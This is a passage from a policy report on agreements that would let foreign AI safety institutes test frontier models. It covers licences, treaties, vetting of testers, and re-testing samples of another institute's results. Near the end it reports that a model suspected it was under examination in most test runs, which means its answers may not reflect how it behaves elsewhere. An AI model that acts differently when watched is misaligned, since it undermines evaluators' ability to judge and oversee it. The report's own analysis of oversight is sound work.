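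Different standards need not rule out reliance. The medicine agreement requires only enough information for each side to apply its own law. If an American report included the model version, test questions, settings and full answers, the AI Office could apply European standards to the results. A report containing only the conclusion that the model was acceptable would be nearly useless to the Office.

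### Can a relying state trust the home institute?

The argument for relying on the home state's institute has four premises:

1. The institute has deeper access to the model than any foreigner could get.
2. It is competent to test the model.
3. Its interests match those of the relying state.
4. It can share enough of its work for the relying state to check it.

A developer's home country may have tested its model, but this is not guaranteed. American officials can examine an American model without an export licence, but US testing before release is voluntary. On paper, the EU's AI Office has a stronger right to see an American model than American agencies do. In Case 3, the relying state would first have to find out whether any Chinese institute had tested the developer's unpublished model.

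An evaluator's competence is harder to establish for AI than it was for medicine because AI testing has no settled methods. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, quote AISI's own view that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. A relying state could still compare institutes by giving each a model with a hidden flaw and seeing which ones found it. This would roughly match the FDA's practice of watching European inspectors at work, and would not require access to anyone's secret model.

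#### Where interests diverge

In Case 2, American and British interests largely match on biological weapons. An engineered virus released in Texas could reach London within days, so American officials have a strong reason to look for that danger and warn their allies.

Hacking is different because a government can protect its own systems first. The White House gave this reason when it asked in September 2026 to delay AISI's access. If AISI had relied on an American report, it would have had to wait for the report instead, and the US government might have been especially reluctant to give early access to a list of what the model could break into.

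A government may also want to keep some findings secret permanently, because an unknown software flaw is useful for spying. The US National Security Agency reportedly exploited a flaw in Windows for more than five years before telling Microsoft about it. Hackers stole and published the agency's tool for exploiting the flaw, and others used it in the WannaCry attack of May 2017. In Britain, one of America's closest intelligence partners, the attack disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts.

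If a model is good at finding such flaws, the same choice would arise many times. An American institute could honestly report that the model had found dozens of flaws without identifying them. Britain would then know the model was dangerous but not which flaws to fix.

The two countries' commercial interests may also differ. A government that wants its country's models to sell abroad has a reason to play down the risks its institute finds. It has much less reason to invent risks, so a state relying on the evaluation can act more confidently on a report that finds a danger than on one that finds none.

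#### What the institute can share

The FDA receives full inspection reports under confidentiality agreements. An AI institute may be unable to send the equivalent, since export rules can cover a model's answers about weapons and the institute may want to keep its test questions secret. Published joint exercises avoid some of these problems by leaving out details. Seah and colleagues identify the models in the third exercise only by letter. This is fine for research on testing methods, but it doesn't help a government decide whether to allow a particular product.

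### Is a report better than no access?

Supporters of reliance can accept most of these objections and still argue that a home institute's report is better than nothing, especially if the institute shares its methods and lets the relying state repeat a sample of the tests.

Repeating a sample of another institute's tests is a fairly powerful check on its results. Suppose an American institute reports 1,000 results, of which 20 are false, and AISI picks 100 at random to repeat. Its sample has about an 88% chance of including at least one false result. Models often fail a task they have previously passed, so AISI would need to repeat each test several times. In the hacking tests, the uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so AISI might need to run each test five times. That would take about 500 runs, half as many as running all 1,000 tests once.

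AISI should choose which tests to repeat only after it has received the results, so that nobody can take extra care over those tests. It should also add some tests of its own, because repeating the American tests could reveal a false result but not a problem in anything the American institute didn't test.

The reply is convincing as long as the report does not become an excuse for refusing access that the relying state would otherwise get. It also depends on the home state allowing the re-tests, which require at least an API connection. China's draft export controls would allow that connection in Case 3. In Case 2, the US government could block it along with all other access, and AISI could not check the report until the model went on sale.

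Reliance could also help in Case 1, where a detailed American report might give the AI Office enough information that it would not need the weights. The Office would still have to decide for itself whether the developer had complied with the AI Act.

### A neutral evaluator

If neither government trusts the other's institute, a third country could do the testing. A developer might also prefer an evaluator that cannot fine it. Singapore is an obvious candidate because its institute has led joint exercises and run a sealed test of a Google model.

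A neutral institute would still face legal obstacles, because the home state's export rules would restrict a Singaporean tester just as they restrict a British one. It might also hesitate to publish a damaging report about a model from a country it depends on for trade or defence.

An international body would be more independent of any one government. The International Atomic Energy Agency employs its own inspectors to check nuclear sites, and a state can object to individuals it does not trust. Its inspectors can enter because states have agreed to let them in, and an AI body would need the same consent.

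Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty under which a network of AI institutes would oversee audits of models above a certain size and could pause their development. They also describe proposals for an international laboratory that would build the most powerful models itself. Its members would own those models jointly, so they would not have to ask a foreign company for access. But one proposal would give the laboratory every model trained with more than 10²⁴ calculations. Leading companies passed that level years ago, so governments would have to take over much of an existing industry.

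More modest cooperation has some support in both China and the West. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) calls for governments to coordinate evaluations so that they produce "comparable, interpretable and reviewable evidence". People from institutions in Beijing and Cambridge led the report, and staff from Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei contributed, but it does not commit those companies or any government.

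In Case 3, a Chinese institute and a neutral one could run the same tests in the developer's data centre in China, and the foreign evaluator could repeat a sample of them through an API. The weights would not leave the country, and a false result would have to get past both institutes and the repeated tests. The Chinese government would still have to let the neutral team in and approve what it took out of the country.

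## What an international access agreement would have to settle

Most of the laws that prevent foreign evaluators from accessing AI models let officials make exceptions. A home state can therefore admit an evaluator without repealing any laws, but it has to choose a legal form for its permission and agree on terms with the evaluating state.

### Six ways to give permission

| Instrument | Who can grant it | How fast | How easily the home state can withdraw it |
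|---|---|---|---|
| Individual licence | The US Commerce Department, after other departments review the application, or China's Ministry of Commerce | Normally within 90 days in the US; about 45 working days in China, in two stages | At once and without notice in the US |
| Standing licence exception for named evaluators | In the US, BIS, by changing its regulations | Months to write, then no wait for each test | At once and without notice |
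| List of approved partners | The department that runs the list | Weeks or months to join, then no wait | By deleting a name |
| Approval under a blocking statute | The authority that the statute names | No deadline in China's Data Security Law | By refusing the next request |
| Memorandum between agencies | The heads of the agencies | Weeks or months | At any time, since it rarely binds anyone |
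| Treaty | The governments, usually with their legislatures' consent | Years | Usually after a notice period |

An individual licence suits Case 1, which involves one developer and one order. But it is too slow for AISI, which sometimes gets less than a week for a whole test.

Since 2007 the Commerce Department has kept a list of approved foreign companies, called "validated end-users", that can receive certain goods without individual licences if they allow American officials to check on them. In August 2025 the department removed the Chinese chip plants of Samsung and SK Hynix from the list but gave them 120 days to adjust, compared with the 90 minutes Anthropic got. The partner list of June 2026 was quicker to set up, but it named only American organisations.

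Governments can easily sign a memorandum and then ignore it. The American and British AI institutes signed one in April 2024 that committed them to work together on testing, but it did not stop the White House from asking developers in 2026 to keep new models from AISI. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) relays a Telegraph report that access returned after Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, lobbied for it privately. Informal permission can be restored as quickly as it is withdrawn, but an institute cannot plan a year's testing on the assumption that a minister will win it back.

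Treaties last longer but take much longer to make. Britain and the United States signed a treaty in 2007 to let approved companies exchange defence equipment without individual licences, and it did not come into force until 2012. The European Commission cannot make a binding agreement by itself. In 1991 it signed one with the United States on sharing information about competition cases, and France sued. The EU's highest court ruled in 1994 that the Commission had needed the approval of the Council, where the member states' ministers sit.

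Despite the delay, a treaty has an advantage in Case 1 because it could protect a developer from a fine, which a memorandum could not do. A treaty that the EU has properly concluded binds the Commission and takes precedence over the AI Act.

The most practical combination is a memorandum that sets the terms and a standing licence exception that gives them legal force. Governments could turn both into a treaty later, once they knew which terms worked.

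### American exceptions for friendly governments

A licence exception in section 740.11 of the Export Administration Regulations already lets exporters send many controlled items to agencies of "cooperating governments" for official use. Those governments include Britain, Japan, Singapore and most of Western Europe.

AISI appears to qualify because it is part of a British government department, but Apollo Research, a private evaluator, does not. The Commission's AI Office probably doesn't either, because this part of the exception refers to national governments. The exception also excludes a long list of sensitive items, and BIS could add frontier models to that list if it ever controlled them by regulation.

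Other parts of section 740.11 are closer in purpose, covering items for official use by international nuclear inspectors and by inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The provisions name Euratom, the EU's nuclear organisation, whose inspectors work for the Commission. American law therefore already makes a standing exception for some of the Commission's inspectors. These provisions mainly concern inspectors' equipment, so they would not cover an AI model, but they are a good precedent for a rule that does.

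The 2025 rule on model weights, which BIS does not enforce, went further. An exception in it would have let developers send controlled weights to many recipients in 18 allied jurisdictions, including Britain and Belgium. If the Commerce Department was once willing to let allied companies hold weights for commercial use, it would struggle to explain why a supervised test by an allied government is more dangerous.

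A new exception for evaluators could name the institutes, limit the purpose to safety testing and exclude copies of the weights. It should cover both the model's answers and foreign staff who visit the developer. It would also have to apply when BIS imposes a licence requirement by letter, because the ordinary exceptions generally do not lift requirements based on who might end up using an item, and the Commerce Department's June order was based partly on that ground. The day after the order, Australian researchers and citizens asked for an "explicit allied carve-out" in their *Open Letter Opposing the Suspension of Australian and US Allies Access* (2026). The State Department would need a matching exemption for weapons data.

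None of this would have helped AISI in Case 2, where the obstacle was a government request rather than a missing licence. To cover such requests, the home state would have to promise in the memorandum not to ask developers to withhold models from the named evaluators.

China could do something similar with less effort. Its ministry already plans automatic licences for joint research and for work on international standards, and could extend them to safety tests by named institutes before finalising the catalogue.

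### Choosing the models

An agreement would have to settle which models it covers. The evaluating state wants to include every model that might be dangerous, but the home state wants a short list and will want to leave out anything it built for its armed forces.

A threshold based on training computation is easy to check but goes out of date. Scholefield and colleagues found that proposals for international agreements set it from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ calculations, and that suggested revision intervals ranged from a couple of months to a year. A threshold based on a model's abilities tracks danger more closely, but somebody has to test the model to know whether it is covered.

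The agreement could cover any general-purpose model trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations, plus any smaller model that either side's tests show can give serious help with weapons or hacking. It would exclude models made only for military use, and a technical committee would review the 10²⁶ threshold every six months.

The agreement would also have to settle who chooses which of these models to test. A home state can steer evaluators away from the worrying ones, while an evaluating state with a free choice can overload a company it dislikes with tests. A fair clause would let the evaluating state choose up to an agreed number of models a year, and let the home state postpone each test once, for up to ten working days, if it gives written reasons.

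### Depth and place

Evaluators will ask for the deepest access they might need, because going back for more is slow, while developers will offer the shallowest they can defend. The agreement should set a default level of access so that the two sides don't have to negotiate from scratch each time. Evaluators could automatically get queries with the safeguards off, the model's visible reasoning, and fine-tuning on the developer's servers. They would also get activations if they explained in writing which question required them. A copy of the weights would always need a separate licence.

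This would give the Commission less than it can demand under its own regulation. It might still accept, because a default that works within days is more useful than a legal right to weights it never receives.

The home state will prefer tests on its own territory, where it can watch them, and the evaluator will prefer to work from its own office. The agreement could make remote testing the rule for queries and fine-tuning, and let the home state require a secure enclave or an inspection room for deeper access. In return, the evaluator could refuse any arrangement that didn't let it check that it was testing the right model.

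### Staff and records

A home state has good reason to fear spies, and barring whole nationalities is a simple response. The EU would find such a rule hard to accept because its institutions recruit from 27 countries. The rule would also exclude good testers who had given no cause for suspicion themselves.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, members receive a list of inspectors in advance and have 30 days to reject individuals. They cannot remove an accepted inspector after receiving notice of an inspection. An AI agreement could copy this, with the added conditions that the evaluating state vets everyone on its list and that nobody on the list may join a competing developer for a year after a test.

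Record-keeping creates a similar tension. An evaluator needs records to repeat its work and defend its findings, but an archive of a model's answers about weapons is itself dangerous. The evaluator could keep its questions, scores and reports, while hazardous answers and activations would go into an encrypted archive in the home state, which could be opened only with keys from both sides. Keeping the records for five years would be sensible, because the Commission normally has that long to impose a fine.

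### Fines, and telling other countries

Developers will cooperate less if every weakness they reveal can cost them money, but a regulator cannot promise to ignore a danger it has seen.

Agreements on evidence sometimes restrict how it can be used. Britain's data agreement with the United States, for example, lets Britain refuse the use of its data in American death penalty cases. An AI agreement could let the evaluating state use findings immediately to order repairs or restrict a model, but let it use them to support a fine only if the developer had concealed the problem or failed to fix it by an agreed date.

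Other governments will want the findings too, especially those that have no access of their own. The home state will worry that each new reader could leak them, which would be serious if they included a list of unpatched software flaws. The evaluating state could therefore share scores and general conclusions with partners named in the agreement, but would need the home state's consent to share details. The only exception should be for findings that show an immediate threat to life or essential services. The evaluating state could then warn the country at risk and tell the home state at the same time.

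### Time before release

Every week of testing before release costs the developer sales, but testing after release is too late to prevent harm. The developer's home government may also want to examine the model first, as the White House did in 2026.

The agreement could require access at least 20 working days before release, the minimum that Charnock and colleagues recommend for black-box and grey-box tests. The home state's tests would run during the same period instead of before it. For minor updates, the period could be five days. If the evaluator did not finish in time, the developer could release the model anyway, so that slow testing could not block the release.

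"Release" also needs a definition, because a company may use a dangerous model internally for months before releasing it. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists weak controls on such use among the ten gaps it identifies. Any time limit tied to release could start when the developer first lets the model work on its own across the company's systems, if that happens before the model goes on sale.

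Any fixed number of days may need revising if AI development speeds up. In a letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham dated 29 November, AISI's directors warned that AI companies now use AI to build their next models (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes their concern that development could accelerate "at the same time as the ability to monitor those systems weakens".

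### Disputes and refusals

An access agreement would need its own way to settle disputes, because courts are too slow for an argument about a model that goes on sale next month, and neither government would want to reveal its secrets to a judge. Many disagreements will be technical, such as whether a test needs access to the model's activations. A panel of three specialists, one from each side and one chosen jointly, could decide those within ten working days, while any access already granted continued. The governments would settle disputes about national security between themselves.

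No home state will sign an agreement without a clause that lets it refuse access when its security is at stake. But if refusing has no consequences, the home state can refuse whenever it likes. The clause could require a senior official to refuse in writing and to offer a substitute, either shallower access or the full report of the home state's own institute. The evaluating state could then announce that it had been unable to test the model and restrict the model as untested, but it could not fine the developer for obeying the home state.

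In Case 1, that would move the pressure from the developer to Washington. The developer would no longer face penalties on both sides, but it could still lose European sales, so it would have a strong reason to lobby for a licence. The American audit law of 2020 put pressure on Beijing in much the same way.

### Proposals for a treaty or convention

Some proposals go well beyond access. The "conditional" treaty that Scholefield and colleagues proposed in 2025 would let AI institutes pause development and would also require audits of a developer's security and how the company is run.

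Their review also describes a disagreement among writers over who should bear the burden of proof, which would decide many cases under such a treaty. Righetti assumes that officials will have to prove a model dangerous, and so looks for tests convincing enough to justify a pause. Miotti and Wasil want developers to prove that their models are safe. Since nobody can currently certify a model as safe, a strict version of this rule could stop frontier development altogether. An access agreement can avoid the dispute by settling only who may test a model, which makes it much easier to sign than a treaty that also decides what happens after testing.

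Britain is pushing hardest for an international deal. On 18 November 2026 the Commons committee invited evidence on how the country could secure a global convention on AI safety and security in 2027, when Britain holds the G20 presidency. After receiving the AISI directors' letter, Prime Minister Andy Burnham published the two-page *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* (2026) on 30 November.

Burnham wants other governments to support a "Manchester Compact". EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) lists its four parts: human intervention when AI goes wrong, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent safety checks, and safeguards against misuse. AISI is due to publish standards for discussion before a G20 meeting in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

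The third part comes closest to model access, but "independent" could mean several things. A government could count its own institute's checks on its own companies as independent and admit no foreign evaluators. If Britain wants the Compact to protect AISI's access, the Compact will have to allow institutes from other countries to do the checking and specify how much access they get. AISI's own results are a reason to ask for more than the ability to query a model. Faisal reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra suspected it was being examined in 85% of AISI's test runs, so its answers may be a poor guide to how it behaves elsewhere.

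Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) backs British leadership but warns that the plan needs support from the United States and China. Barker doubts that Burnham will keep to a timetable that ends with a summit in Manchester in November 2027 (*What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, 2026). In a January debate, one member of the House of Lords cited the Chemical Weapons Convention as an encouraging precedent (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 29th January 2026*, 2026), but governments negotiated that treaty for more than a decade.

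Britain also plans to seek international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). If the talks stall, AISI could end 2027 with neither a convention nor a statutory right of access. Wingate (2026) reported in *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules* that Britain had not signed a Finland-led declaration on human control of AI.

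The US government is the larger obstacle. Stan (2026) reports in *'Rise to this moment'* that Burnham announced an AI defence partnership with the United States in a September speech at the United Nations and promoted global rules, which President Trump rejects. Butcher notes that Trump prefers American companies to police themselves. A memorandum and a licence exception need only the administration's agreement, but a treaty would also need approval from two-thirds of the Senate.

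Talks between other governments have made little progress on testing. American and European officials agreed in April 2024 that their AI institutes would exchange scientific information, which is useful but gives nobody a right to test a model. American and Chinese officials discussed AI risks in Geneva that May without announcing any agreement. By the summer of 2026 the two countries were moving further apart, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). In September, Democrats on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, whose party did not control the White House, urged more diplomacy with China on AI.

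### Would access help a rival?

The most serious objection to any of these agreements is that it could give a competitor technology or information it lacks. Even without theft, a foreign government would learn from an honest test what the model can do, perhaps weeks before the public finds out. This early knowledge would matter a great deal if the model is good at hacking.

Supporters of access can reply that most of the clauses above keep the weights with the developer, limit how long testers have access, and record who the testers are. Foreign governments can also buy access to most models once they go on sale, so a test before release usually gives those governments only a short head start.

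Poor security at AI companies is a weaker argument for allowing foreign access than it looks. Butcher reports that Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at AISI, told the Guardian that the companies lack the security to stop a hostile state from stealing their models. If he is right, a vetted British tester is hardly the main threat. But poor security is also a reason to create fewer new accounts and connections, since the evaluator may be easier to steal from than the developer.

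The case for access is convincing between allies. Britain would gain little by stealing an American model and would lose a great deal if caught. The remaining danger is carelessness. Vetting, short-lived accounts and a ban on copying the model deal with much of it.

The objection is much stronger between the United States and China. Each would expect the other's testers to report to an intelligence agency, and today's secure chips may not withstand an attack by a determined state. Scher and Thiergart suggest that physical inspection can often replace technology that is not ready, though each country would have to admit the other's inspectors to its data centres. A first agreement could leave out inspection and cover only API tests of models that each country already sells to foreigners, with the safeguards on. Each side would learn little new, but the two institutes could compare results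 and practise handling a disagreement before either asked to see anything secret.
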